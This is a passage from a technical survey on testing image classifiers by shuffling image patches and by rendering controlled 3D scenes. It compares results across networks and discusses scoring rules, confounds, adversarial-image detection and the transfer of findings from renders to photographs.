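Zhang and Zhu's standard network correctly classified 83.32% of test images from Caltech-256, a collection of about 30,600 photographs in 257 categories. After 4×4 shuffling, it still correctly classified 51.50% of the images it had originally got right, or 0.5150 × 83.32 = 42.9% of the test set. If shuffling corrected none of the network's earlier mistakes, its accuracy on the shuffled test set was also 42.9%, and its relative accuracy was 51.5%. Any corrections would make relative accuracy higher. Random guessing among 257 categories would be right 0.39% of the time, so without corrections the chance-adjusted score is (42.91 − 0.39) / (83.32 − 0.39) = 51.3%.

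The adjustment hardly matters with so many classes, but it does with ten. If accuracy on a ten-class test falls from 90% to 46%, relative accuracy is 51% and the chance-adjusted score is 45%. A network that was only guessing would still have a relative accuracy of 11%.

The rule for counting an answer as correct can affect the result more than the choice of score. When Burgert and colleagues compared networks with people, they counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right class a probability above 0.5. Under this rule, a ResNet-50 with basic training had a relative accuracy of 27.6% on a 6×6 grid, compared with 36.1% under the usual rule, which takes the highest-scoring class as the answer. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 64.7% and 74.8%.

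### Results for a standard ResNet-18

Zhang and Zhu tested ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, and their training included no shuffled images. The table gives accuracy before shuffling, followed by the percentage of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after shuffling.

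| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 83 | 84.76 | 51.50 | 10.84 |
| Caltech-256 | Underfitted | 69 | 75.59 | 33.41 | 6.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 72 | 66.73 | 24.87 | 4.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Underfitted | 60 | 59.22 | 23.62 | 4.38 |

On Caltech-256, the standard network tolerated 2×2 shuffling well, but lost about half its correct answers at 4×4 and most of the rest at 8×8. At 8×8 it still classified 9% of the test images correctly, about 23 times the success rate of uniform guessing.

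Zhang and Zhu also trained the underfitted network on ordinary images, but deliberately left it less accurate so that they could compare it fairly with adversarially trained networks, which also make more mistakes on ordinary images. On Caltech-256, it scored 18 points lower than the standard network after 4×4 shuffling, although nothing in its training encouraged it to use the arrangement of parts. Weak training alone can therefore cause a low score after shuffling, so testers should compare networks of similar accuracy before concluding that one depends more on configuration than another.

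Zhang and Zhu attribute the lower scores on Tiny ImageNet to its resolution, arguing that shuffling destroys more useful features in a low-resolution image. They enlarged these images from 64 to 224 pixels, which adds no detail, so a patch on the 8×8 grid contains only 8 by 8 original pixels. But resolution can't be the only factor. A Tiny ImageNet patch on the 2×2 grid has 32 by 32 original pixels, about as many as the 28 by 28 in a Caltech-256 patch on the 8×8 grid, yet the standard network scored 66.73% on the former and 10.84% on the latter. How much of the object each patch contains must matter too. The two datasets also have different classes. A cleaner test would be to shrink the Caltech-256 images to 64 pixels, enlarge them again and repeat the shuffling.

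### Training on shuffled images

Shuffling patches at test time shows whether a trained network needs their usual arrangement. The results can be very different from those of training on shuffled images, which shows what a network can learn without that arrangement.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, scrambled the individual pixels of every training and test image in the same fixed order. The accuracy of a convolutional network similar to VGG-16 fell from 88.9% to 57.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST. A fully connected network scored 59.3% on CIFAR-10 with or without scrambling, because it gives every pixel its own weight and can learn the same weights in a different order.

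Shuffling every image in the same order removes no information, because each part of the original picture always ends up in the same place. The convolutional network lost accuracy because its small filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related. When Ivan replaced all the convolutional layers with two whose filters read pixels spaced four apart, accuracy on the scrambled images rose to 62%. Ivan also shuffled whole squares in a fixed order. Larger squares did less harm, but even a 4×4 grid lowered accuracy considerably. These results concern how well the architecture suits the data, so they are not evidence about what an ordinary trained network uses.

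### Shuffling inside the network

Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, left the images intact and shuffled the positions in the feature maps of later layers. They drew a new order for each map at every pass, which also separates features that came from the same place. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

| Layers shuffled | Shuffled during training | Shuffled during testing | Accuracy |
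|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 74.10 |
| Last 30% | No | Yes | 23.49 |
| Last 30% | Yes | Yes | 74.07 |
| Last 54% | Yes | Yes | 71.44 |
| Last 77% | Yes | Yes | 57.05 |

The network lost less than 3 points of accuracy when it learned to classify without positional information in more than half its layers. But a normally trained network lost 51 points when Fan and colleagues shuffled positions in just the last 30% of its layers. A network can therefore depend on information even if it could have learned to classify accurately without it.

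The small loss also doesn't show that arrangement is unimportant for recognising the images, because the early layers can record how parts fit together before the shuffling begins. The last 54% of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers is seven layers. By the receptive-field formula, a unit just before those seven in a standard VGG-16 has a receptive field 32 pixels wide, the full width of a CIFAR-100 image. With the last ten layers shuffled, the intact layers have receptive fields at most 10 pixels wide, and accuracy drops by 17 points.

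### Vision transformers

A vision transformer adds a position code to each patch of its input because attention alone ignores order. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that DeiT transformers lost less accuracy than convolutional networks when patches were shuffled. A transformer without position codes still classified images reasonably well and was even less sensitive to shuffling. Naseer and colleagues concluded that position codes contribute little to correct classification.

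These networks need a carefully chosen shuffling grid. The DeiT models divide a 224-pixel image into 14×14 squares, each 16 pixels wide. Accuracy peaked when the shuffling grid was also 14×14, since this moved the squares without changing their contents. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) notes that such a shuffle is equivalent to shuffling the position codes, and its tests use only patches whose width is a multiple of the width of the model's squares. The usual 4×4 and 8×8 grids don't meet this condition, because their patches are 56 and 28 pixels wide, and neither width is a multiple of 16. Grids of 2×2, 7×7 and 14×14 do.

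Later results make the contrast between the two kinds of network less clear. Burgert and colleagues measured relative accuracy for a wider set of networks in 2025:

| Network | Type | 3×3 | 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | Convolutional | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Convolutional | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Convolutional | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Convolutional | 92.6 | 42.3 |
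| MobileNetV3 | Convolutional | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| ViT | Transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| DeiT | Transformer | 93.8 | 73.0 |
| CLIP ViT | Transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Changing how a ResNet-50 was trained more than doubled its score at 6×6 and brought it close to the ViT. DeiT was also trained with heavy augmentation (random alterations to the training images), so some of its advantage in the 2021 comparison may have come from training rather than attention. DeiT and CLIP still lead the table, but they have about three times as many weights as the ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 networks, and CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, so their lead can't be credited to architecture alone.

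### Artificial edges

Shuffling joins patches that weren't adjacent in the original image, which creates straight edges along the seams. A network might misclassify the shuffled image because of these edges rather than the new arrangement.

Burgert and colleagues tested this by shuffling an image, copying a two-pixel-wide strip along each seam, and pasting the strips over the original image. The result has a similar grid of artificial lines, but its patches stay in place. The table compares relative accuracy on these images and on shuffled ones.

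| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 2×2 | 95.0 | 92.1 |
| | 4×4 | 80.9 | 54.8 |
| | 8×8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 2×2 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| | 4×4 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| | 8×8 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 2×2 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| | 4×4 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| | 8×8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the lines alone don't explain the loss of accuracy. This is clearest for ConvNeXtV2 on the 8×8 grid, where the lines lowered accuracy by 9 points and shuffling lowered it by 65. But for the ResNet-50 with modern training, the lines at 4×4 account for 13 of the 16 points lost. Without this control, a tester might attribute nearly all of that loss to the patches' new arrangement.

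The control may exaggerate the effect of the seams because each overlaid strip adds two abrupt changes, one along each edge, while a seam in a shuffled image is only one. The strips also interrupt continuous contours.

The tester can also leave grey gaps between the patches in both the shuffled and unshuffled versions. On a 4×4 grid, the tester can trim every patch from 56 to 50 pixels wide and high and separate them with 8-pixel gaps, since 4 × 50 + 3 × 8 = 224. Both versions then have the same gaps and lack the same pixels, so the difference in accuracy reflects the arrangement more directly. The network's training images also lack these gaps, so the tester should report how much the gaps alone reduce accuracy.

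### Rotating patches in place

Patch rotation turns each square in place, which breaks contours at the seams but preserves the coarse layout. If a network classifies images with rotated patches much more accurately than images with shuffled ones, it probably uses that layout.

Rotating patches can also lower accuracy more than shuffling them. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 with a modern recipe and obtained 75.92% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, 53.82% after 4×4 shuffling and 46.54% after 4×4 rotation. Yet rotation preserves more of an image's edges. Burgert and colleagues measured shape preservation in 800 images on a scale from 0 to 1 and, with a 6×6 grid, found 0.29 for rotation and 0.18 for shuffling. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that rotation changes the direction of every edge inside a patch, and a convolutional filter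 responds in the same way to a pattern that has moved but not to one that has turned. Patch rotation is therefore a useful second test, but it does not isolate the effect of position.

Kihara and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from event-camera recordings. Event cameras register changes in brightness, so their recordings emphasise edges. This ResNet-34 scored 70.80% on ordinary images, 37.48% after shuffling and 31.61% after rotation. It kept 53% of its original score after shuffling, while the other network kept 71%. Kihara and colleagues interpret the larger drop as greater dependence on shape. The cue-conflict test, which combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, also indicated greater dependence on shape, so the interpretation has more support than it would from shuffling alone.

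### Small objects, familiar damage and human viewers

A small object can fit inside one patch, so that shuffling moves it without cutting it up. On a 2×2 grid, this happens to an object 50 pixels wide in about half of its possible positions. The network's prediction may then stay the same even if it relies entirely on the object's overall shape. To avoid this, the tester can crop each image around its object before shuffling, or report results separately for small and large objects. Scores for each class are also worth reporting. A ResNet-50's average relative accuracy over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 24% on a 6×6 grid, but shuffling had unusually little effect on some classes, including corn, zebra and stone wall.

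Some training augmentations can make a classifier's training images more like shuffled ones. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. Both create straight artificial edges and incomplete objects, as shuffling does. The modern ResNet-50 in the tables was trained with both, whereas the basic one was trained only with random crops and mirror images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may have affected their results.

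Greater tolerance of artificial lines doesn't seem to explain the modern network's advantage on the finest grid. At 8×8, lines alone reduced the two ResNet-50s to almost the same relative accuracy, 54.0% and 55.4%, but after shuffling the modern one kept 34.4% and the other only 6.9%. Training on images with displaced or missing pieces may still have helped the modern network. Training the same architecture with and without CutMix and random erasing, and keeping the rest of the training unchanged, would test this.

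A human baseline shows how much recognisable content remains after shuffling. In the comparison by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 76% of their accuracy when images were shuffled on a 6×6 grid, so a network that fails on most of those images is missing information that people can use. Each participant should see only one version of each photograph, because remembering the original would make the shuffled one easier to recognise.

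### Shuffling as a detector of adversarial images

*ShuffleDetect* uses shuffling to detect adversarial perturbations, on the assumption that shuffling disrupts a perturbation more than the object in the picture. The detector cuts a 224×224-pixel image into sixteen 56×56-pixel patches, classifies the image with its patches in 100 different orders, and compares each prediction with the one for the unshuffled image. If more than 51% of the predictions differ, it flags the image as adversarial.

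Tests on ten convolutional networks used about 9,500 adversarial images from eight attacks. The detector flagged all the images from targeted attacks and 87.79% of those from untargeted attacks. It also flagged 32.7% of ordinary images, a serious problem where attacks are rare. If one image in 100 is adversarial and the attacks are untargeted, only about 3% of the flagged images will be adversarial. Checking an image took about 8 seconds, nearly all of it to classify the shuffled copies, which can be done in parallel.

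The false-positive rate comes from only 100 photographs in ten classes, and the tests did not measure how object size affects detection. The attacks were also fairly mild. For example, the L∞ version of PGD could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet.

None of the eight attacks was designed to evade the detector. All the tests used the same 100 patch orders, and *ShuffleDetect* warns that an attacker might guess such a fixed set and adapt to it. Drawing new orders for each image would remove that weakness, but an attacker could still search for a perturbation that keeps the image misclassified under many random shuffles, much as attackers average gradients over the randomness in other defences.

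## Rendering test scenes from 3D models

The tests described so far alter finished photographs, so they cannot show how a network responds when the object is turned, the light comes from the other side or the camera moves back. A network may well fail after such a change. To test this, a tester can build the scene on a computer. Rendering software takes a 3D model of an object, a virtual camera and a virtual light, and computes the image the camera would record. The tester can change any one property of the scene while keeping the rest the same.

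### Why photographs cannot show the cause

Suppose a network recognises canoes in most photographs but misses them in photographs taken from bridges. The bridge photographs show the canoe from above, smaller, and surrounded by more water. Any of these differences could cause the errors, and collecting more bridge photographs won't reveal which, because the differences will keep occurring together.

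ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in people's homes, deliberately includes unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that the accuracy of object detectors trained on ImageNet falls by 40–45% on it. The fall shows that the detectors rely on something ImageNet photographs have in common, but each ObjectNet photograph changes several properties at once, so nobody can tell how much each one contributes. A tester can change the background alone by pasting a new one into a photograph, but *PUG* (2023), which presents a collection of rendered images, notes that the viewpoint and the time of day are hard to change afterwards.

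In a rendered scene, each of these properties is a scene factor, a setting the tester can change independently. If a network recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, with the same camera and light, the background caused the failure.

### Obtaining 3D models

In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,618 3D models covering 560 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, more models and classes than earlier collections of this kind. They searched Sketchfab, an online library of 3D models, for each class and noted up to eight photorealistic candidates. They dropped models that were AI-generated or whose licences restricted reuse. Then they inspected every remaining file by hand, removed display stands and scenery, and split files that contained several objects.

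The models also needed a common size and orientation. Without a common size, the same camera distance would make some objects look much larger than others. The team centred each object and scaled it so that its furthest point lay 0.5 units from the centre. A program then turned the objects of each class to face the same way, and a person corrected its mistakes.

Half the classes in the collection have four models or fewer. It includes more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammal classes, including five of the 118 dog breeds. Results from it are therefore more informative about how networks classify man-made objects than about how they distinguish similar animals.

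### Choosing factors and ranges

MAPS has nine scene factors:

| Element | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Azimuth (direction around the object) | Full circle |
| | Elevation (height of the viewpoint) | Half circle |
| | Distance | 1 to 8 |
| | Roll (tilt of the picture) | Full circle |
| Light | Azimuth | Full circle |
| | Elevation | Half circle |
| | Power | 0.1 to 1 |
| Background | Hue | Full colour circle |
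| | Saturation | 0 to 1 |

The pipeline renders the object alone against a plain background, with its own colours and materials fixed. It does not yet support occlusion, texture changes, a ground surface or other objects.

The range of distances tested strongly affects the results. An object at distance 8 looks about one-eighth as wide as at distance 1. If it filled a 224-pixel image at distance 1, it would be about 28 pixels wide at distance 8, the width of a single patch in an 8×8 shuffle. A tester who stopped at distance 2 would find that distance matters much less.

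### Checking that a network can recognise each object

A network may misclassify a render because the 3D model is poor rather than because of the scene factors. For each object, Galella and colleagues therefore looked for at least one scene in which a network classified it correctly.

They used CMA-ES, a search method that improves a population of candidates using only their scores. It doesn't need gradients, which their non-differentiable renderer can't supply. The search begins with a bell-shaped distribution centred on a random scene in the nine-factor space. In each round it draws a few scenes from the distribution, renders them and scores each by the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. It then moves the centre towards the best scenes and stretches the distribution along directions that improved the score. The search stops when the network classifies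 one of the images correctly. If that hasn't happened after 100 rounds, it restarts elsewhere, up to ten times in all.

AlexNet recognised 98.6% of the objects in at least one scene, and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 each recognised 99.5%. Only five objects went unrecognised by all three networks. Most were long and thin, such as a bullet train and a chain, and filled few pixels even at distance 1. When the camera could move closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

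A pass is weak evidence that an object is easy to recognise, because the search was for an image that would produce the right label. The 3D scarf models passed, but none of the 20 networks in the main experiment recognised a scarf in any sampled scene. The scarf is probably an exception, since the search was short for most objects, with a median of seven rounds for ViT-B/16.

### Latin hypercube sampling

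With nine factors, a regular grid soon becomes too large. Three values per factor require 3⁹ = 19,683 scenes for each object, and five require almost two million. Galella and colleagues instead chose 5,000 scenes per object by Latin hypercube sampling.

To draw n scenes, this method divides the range of every factor into n equal strips. It uses each strip exactly once, picks a random value inside it, and combines the strips of different factors in random order. Four scenes with two factors might look like this:

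| Scene | Camera distance | Strip | Light power | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 1st | 0.61 | 3rd |
| B | 3.4 | 2nd | 0.18 | 1st |
| C | 5.9 | 3rd | 0.92 | 4th |
| D | 7.0 | 4th | 0.40 | 2nd |

With four scenes, the Latin hypercube samples four distances and four light levels, while a 2×2 grid covers only two of each. With 5,000 scenes, the hypercube samples 5,000 values of every factor, spread evenly over its range.

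Each factor is spread evenly over its range, but particular combinations of factors can still be rare. If a network fails only when three factors each fall within a certain tenth of their range, about five of the 5,000 scenes will show the failure. Testers who need such cases search for the worst view instead of sampling.

Another design changes one factor at a time, which makes each comparison easy to interpret but can't show whether two individually harmless changes are harmful together. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), a study of how vision networks represent viewing direction, renders the same camera views again with a different light position, different object colours or a different floor. It then varies everything together, and finally replaces the simple shapes with scanned household objects.

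### Attributing failures with a regression

After rendering and classifying the 5,000 scenes, the tester has nine settings and one margin for each. A negative margin means a wrong answer. A linear regression finds the weighted sum of the settings that best predicts it:

margin ≈ β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉

Galella and colleagues first rescaled each setting and the margin to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of −0.5 then means that raising the setting by one standard deviation lowers the predicted margin by half a standard deviation.

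The following numbers are invented to show how to read such a regression. A network classifies 5,000 renders of a mug. Its margin has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and the coefficients are:

| Factor | Coefficient (invented) |
|---|---|
| Camera distance | −0.60 |
| Camera roll | 0.30 |
| Background saturation | −0.20 |
| Camera elevation | 0.05 |
| Light power | 0.05 |
| The other four | about 0 |

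Distances spread evenly from 1 to 8 have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Moving the camera one standard deviation, from 4.5 to 6.5, lowers the predicted margin by 0.60 × 2.5 = 1.5, from 1.0 to −0.5, so the network is likely to be wrong. The predicted margin reaches zero at a distance of about 5.8. Changing the light power by one standard deviation changes the predicted margin by only 0.05 × 2.5, or about 0.13.

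A roll of 359° is almost the same as a roll of 1°, so the regression replaces the angle with its sine and cosine, each with its own coefficient. If these are 0.18 and −0.24, the overall coefficient for roll is their combined size, √(0.18² + 0.24²) = 0.30. It measures how much roll matters, but not which angle is best.

Because Latin hypercube sampling leaves the factors almost uncorrelated, the square of each coefficient is roughly the share of the margin's variance that the factor explains. Here the squares are 0.36, 0.09, 0.04, 0.0025 and 0.0025, so the factors together explain about half of the variance. The rest comes from effects that the linear fit does not capture, so the tester should report the explained share with the coefficients.

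A linear regression may miss the effect of camera elevation. If the network recognises the mug from the side but fails from directly above and below, the best straight line is nearly flat, and the coefficient is close to zero. Adding the square of the elevation to the regression lets it fit this curve. With a coefficient of −0.40 for the squared term, the predicted margin would be about 2.1 from the side and −1.2 from directly above or below. Galella and colleagues ran a second regression that included such squares, along with the product of every pair of factors to show whether the effect of one factor depends on another.

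### What the regression found

The main experiment tested 20 networks, all trained only on ImageNet, on objects from 100 of the 560 classes. Fifteen of the networks were convolutional and five were transformers. On average, camera distance had the largest coefficient, and the margin consistently fell as the camera moved away. Camera roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had sizeable effects, but the three lighting factors mattered less. In the second regression, elevation had a strong curved effect like the one in the example, with the margin falling steeply at very high and very low viewpoints. Distance and elevation were among the three strongest factors for every network, whatever its accuracy on ImageNet.

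Galella and colleagues attribute this shared weakness to ImageNet, since photographers presumably take few pictures from far away or directly overhead. That is plausible, but they did not measure the distances and angles in ImageNet's photographs. Part of the effect of distance must come from lost detail, because a very small object gives any viewer less information. The experiment had no human participants for comparison. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) raises the same difficulty in a study of models that score how well a render matches a text. Moving the camera from overhead to eye level shifted the scores of one family of these models by 21–39%, but some of that shift may be justified, because the camera angle changes what a person can see.

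Measuring accuracy alone would have missed some of the differences between networks. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet are almost equally accurate on ImageNet (69.76% and 69.78%) and have similar average accuracy on the rendered scenes, but they differ clearly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power.

When Galella and colleagues grouped the networks by their coefficients, AlexNet was separate from the rest, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, was grouped with the transformers instead of the older convolutional networks. They conclude that detailed design choices matter more than whether a network uses convolution or attention. Several of ConvNeXt's design choices come from transformers, such as cutting the image into patches at the first layer. But ConvNeXt and the Swin transformers also share a modern training recipe, and such a recipe alone more than doubled a ResNet-50's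 relative accuracy after 6×6 shuffling. Training the older architectures the same way would show how much of the grouping comes from design.

The coefficients do not rank the networks by overall robustness, because the rescaling is separate for each network and object. A network whose margin barely changes can have the same coefficients as one whose margin varies widely.

### Changing a scene live with Perturber

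Perturber, a web application that Sietzen and colleagues released in 2021, helps testers find questions to investigate with a large sample. It shows a 3D scene with a dog or a vehicle beside the network's top five predictions, and both update as the user moves a slider. More than 20 controls change the camera, lighting, background, texture, colours and fine or coarse image detail. The user can also morph a dog into a cat, changing shape and texture separately, or upload another 3D model.

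Perturber includes both tests from the earlier sections. One slider shuffles the image's patches. A button runs one PGD step of size ε/8 against a network the user chooses, and the user can then fade the perturbation in and out.

For each unit inside the network, the application also shows a synthetic image that strongly activates it and a map of where the current scene activates it. The network is Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, and users can compare the standard version with two others. One was trained adversarially, and the other was trained on photographs repainted in various artistic styles, which makes texture a poor guide to the class. Both started from the standard network's weights, so the same unit tends to respond to similar things in all three versions.

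The standard network still predicted a dog breed for the rendered dog after shuffling on grids as fine as 7×7. One unit that responds to dog faces looking left stayed active on patches with parts of the face or textured body. Sietzen and colleagues take this as evidence that overall shape has little influence on the prediction. The result contrasts with the ResNet-50 that kept only 28% of its accuracy on a 6×6 grid, but the two are hard to compare because this test used one dog in one scene and counted any breed as a success, and more than a tenth of all ImageNet classes are dogs.

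Other changes to the dog also suggest that the standard network relies on texture. It predicted a cat breed when the dog kept its shape but was given a cat's texture, but not when the dog was given a cat's shape. When the user removed the texture, leaving a smooth white surface, the standard network predicted "piggy bank". The adversarially trained version predicted "Siberian husky", and the version trained on repainted photographs also still classified the object as a dog.

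One attack perturbed a rendered image of a fire truck to make the network classify it as "badger". As the perturbation grew stronger, the unit display showed that some units in the standard network that normally respond to cats became more active, and the probability of "fire engine" fell to 0.1%. In the adversarially trained version, the same units hardly reacted, although the probability of "fire engine" still fell to 6%.

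### Weaknesses of an adversarially trained network

Sietzen and colleagues asked five machine-learning researchers to explore Perturber, most of them for about an hour. Three noticed that the adversarially trained network seemed easily confused by changes such as rotation and zoom, and two noticed the same with changes of background. These impressions are best treated as hypotheses, because the sample is small and three of the five researchers are co-authors of the study. Sietzen and colleagues tested two of these hypotheses on a different architecture, using a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one.

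The test for backgrounds was an existing one, in which objects from nine broad classes appear on real backgrounds chosen to mislead the network. The standard network classified 22.3% of the images correctly and the adversarially trained network 12.3%, barely more than the 11.1% expected from guessing.

For rotation, they rendered four 3D models from seven directions between −70° and 70°, at two camera heights and two distances. In each set of seven views, one served as the reference. The fluctuation score takes the ten classes with the highest logits in the reference view and measures how far their logits move in the other views:

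f = Σ ‖z_ref − z_view‖₂ / s, summed over the views

Here z holds the ten logits, and s is the standard deviation of all the logits in the reference view, which keeps networks with larger logits from scoring higher for that reason alone. The adversarially trained network had the higher score for three of the four objects.

The rotation result is the weaker of the two because it covers few objects and its score measures how much the outputs change rather than how often the classifier is wrong. If all ten logits rise by the same amount, the score goes up but the predicted class stays the same. Counting wrong answers, or tracking the margin as MAPS does, would test the hypothesis more directly.

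The background result has more support. Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and compared how much accuracy 20 adversarially trained ResNets and standard ones lost when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 perturbations lost more accuracy than the standard networks, but only five of the ten trained against L∞ perturbations did. One ResNet-50 trained with a large L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

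Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images, which could explain a low score on any harder test. To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy on ObjectNet by accuracy on ImageNet, and the adversarially trained networks still did worse. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the usual backgrounds in place, the corresponding ratio was about the same for all the networks. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples to this pattern when training uses smaller perturbations.

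### PUG and 3DB

Two earlier systems give the tester different kinds of control. *PUG* uses Unreal Engine, software made for video games, and its collection for testing ImageNet classifiers consists of finished images. 3DB (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a program that renders scenes to order with Blender, the free software that MAPS also uses.

| | *PUG*, ImageNet collection | *3DB* | *MAPS* |
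|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 724, in 151 classes | Supplied by the tester; 16 classes in the main experiments | 2,618, in 560 classes |
| Controls | Background, size, texture, light intensity, orientation of camera and object | Background, orientation, zoom, texture, occlusion, time of day and any the tester adds | Nine factors for camera, light and background |
| Variation | One factor at a time | Any combination | All factors together |
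| Release | 88,328 images | Program, guides, 3D models and settings | 3D models and code, promised on publication |

PUG is the quickest to use because the tester only has to run the network on its images. It also comes with a Python library for requesting new scenes. Each takes about a second to render on a graphics processor, so 5,000 scenes of one object take less than an hour and a half. Leclerc and colleagues report that 3DB takes about 15 seconds per image with their detailed backgrounds. Rendering 5,000 of these images one at a time would take 21 hours, but 3DB can divide the work among many machines.

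PUG and MAPS report different results for lighting. All eleven networks listed in PUG had their lowest accuracy on images with varied light intensity. A ResNet-50 scored 13.6% on these, compared with 29.5% for varied backgrounds and 35.7% for varied size. In MAPS, lighting mattered less than the camera. The two collections use different light levels and different measures, so neither ranking of the factors is likely to hold in general. Their results for camera angle are easier to reconcile. In PUG, tilting the camera sideways (roll) reduced every network's accuracy more than moving it around the object did, and roll was also one of the stronger factors in MAPS.

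3DB is useful because the tester can follow up a result with a new experiment. Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on a coffee mug and coloured the mug's surface by the network's accuracy when each part was visible. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. Since mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, the team suspected that the network was relying on the coffee, and wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of coffee, milk and water. The network's prediction stayed the same for all the liquids in only 20.7% of the camera positions. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and milk or water shifted its predictions towards labels such as "cup" and "bucket".

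Changing several controls at once also revealed failures that testing each one separately would miss. The ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at twice the normal zoom, but not when the orange was in front of one brightly lit mountain landscape.

### Whether the failures carry over to photographs

A network trained on photographs may misclassify an image just because it is rendered. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues rendered 272,000 images of everyday objects in a kitchen for *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022). The smallest ConvNeXt scored 82.1% on ImageNet and 24.7% on these renders. Much of that difference comes from the deliberately difficult scenes. When the objects were large and unobstructed, the largest ConvNeXt had the right class among its top five predictions 93.8% of the time.

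Accuracy on simple scenes varies greatly from one 3D model to another. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects in easy poses on a white background and compared the ResNet-18's accuracy on these renders with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class. It scored 17.5% on the rendered bowl but 84% on photographs of bowls, and 100% on the rendered baseball but 66% on photographs of baseballs. Accuracy on renders is therefore not a reliable estimate of accuracy on photographs.

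Ruiz and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from an easily recognised reference scene. They keep only the objects that the network classifies correctly in that scene, then count how many it still classifies correctly after one factor changes. (Zhang and Zhu's score for shuffled patches follows the same principle.) By this measure, ConvNeXt generally handled unusual viewpoints better than Swin transformers of equal size, and it handled small objects better at most model sizes. Swin did better when another object hid most of the target. The two families therefore have different strengths, even though they fall into the same group in MAPS.

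This measure removes objects that the network can't recognise in renders at all, but a changed factor could still affect renders and photographs differently. To test this, Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D copy of a real studio and, for each of several objects, chose five renders that a ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then used a phone app that overlaid the render on the camera's view to place the real objects in the same positions, and photographed them. The network was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Because half of the chosen renders were misclassified, chance agreement would have been about 50%. Results agreed less often for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug or a sandal.

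*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compared the effect of hiding part of a car in synthetic images with its effect in images made from photographs of two cars. The rank correlation averaged 0.91, where 1 would mean that the effects had the same order in both, though their sizes could still differ. Perturber's background result, found with a rendered race car in one architecture, also held for real images in another.

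When networks are trained on renders, their performance on synthetic images may not carry over to real ones. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) tested detectors for industrial parts that had trained only on synthetic images. On real images, the two best lost about 4 to 7 points of average precision when only a rough match with the object's position was required, and 14 to 16 points under a stricter rule. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, estimated a satellite's orientation from single images. More data and better features reduced the error from 1.65 to 1.03 radians on synthetic images, but by only 0.05 radians on real images of a mock-up under a harsh lamp. The simulator left out bright reflections, hard shadows and overexposure.

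These results concern training, so they don't measure how well a test on renders predicts failures on photographs. But together with the metal objects in Leclerc and colleagues' studio, they suggest that findings about shiny surfaces and harsh light are the least likely to carry over to photographs. A tester can check this by recreating some of the most important failures with real objects, and should also recreate some scenes that the network classified correctly as renders. If the network also fails on photographs of those scenes, the cause may be something the renders left out.

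## Searching for failures and making test images with generative models

Galella and colleagues spread 5,000 scenes of each object evenly over their nine scene factors. A tester can instead search for scenes that the network gets wrong, using its earlier answers to choose what to try next. A search can show that a failure exists but, unlike even sampling, can't estimate how often the network fails. Both methods can use 3D models, reconstructions of real objects or images from generative models.

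### What each method can establish

A failure rate applies only to the range of scenes sampled. If a network misclassifies 1,500 of 5,000 randomly drawn scenes, its failure rate over that range is about 30%, with a standard error of 0.65 percentage points.

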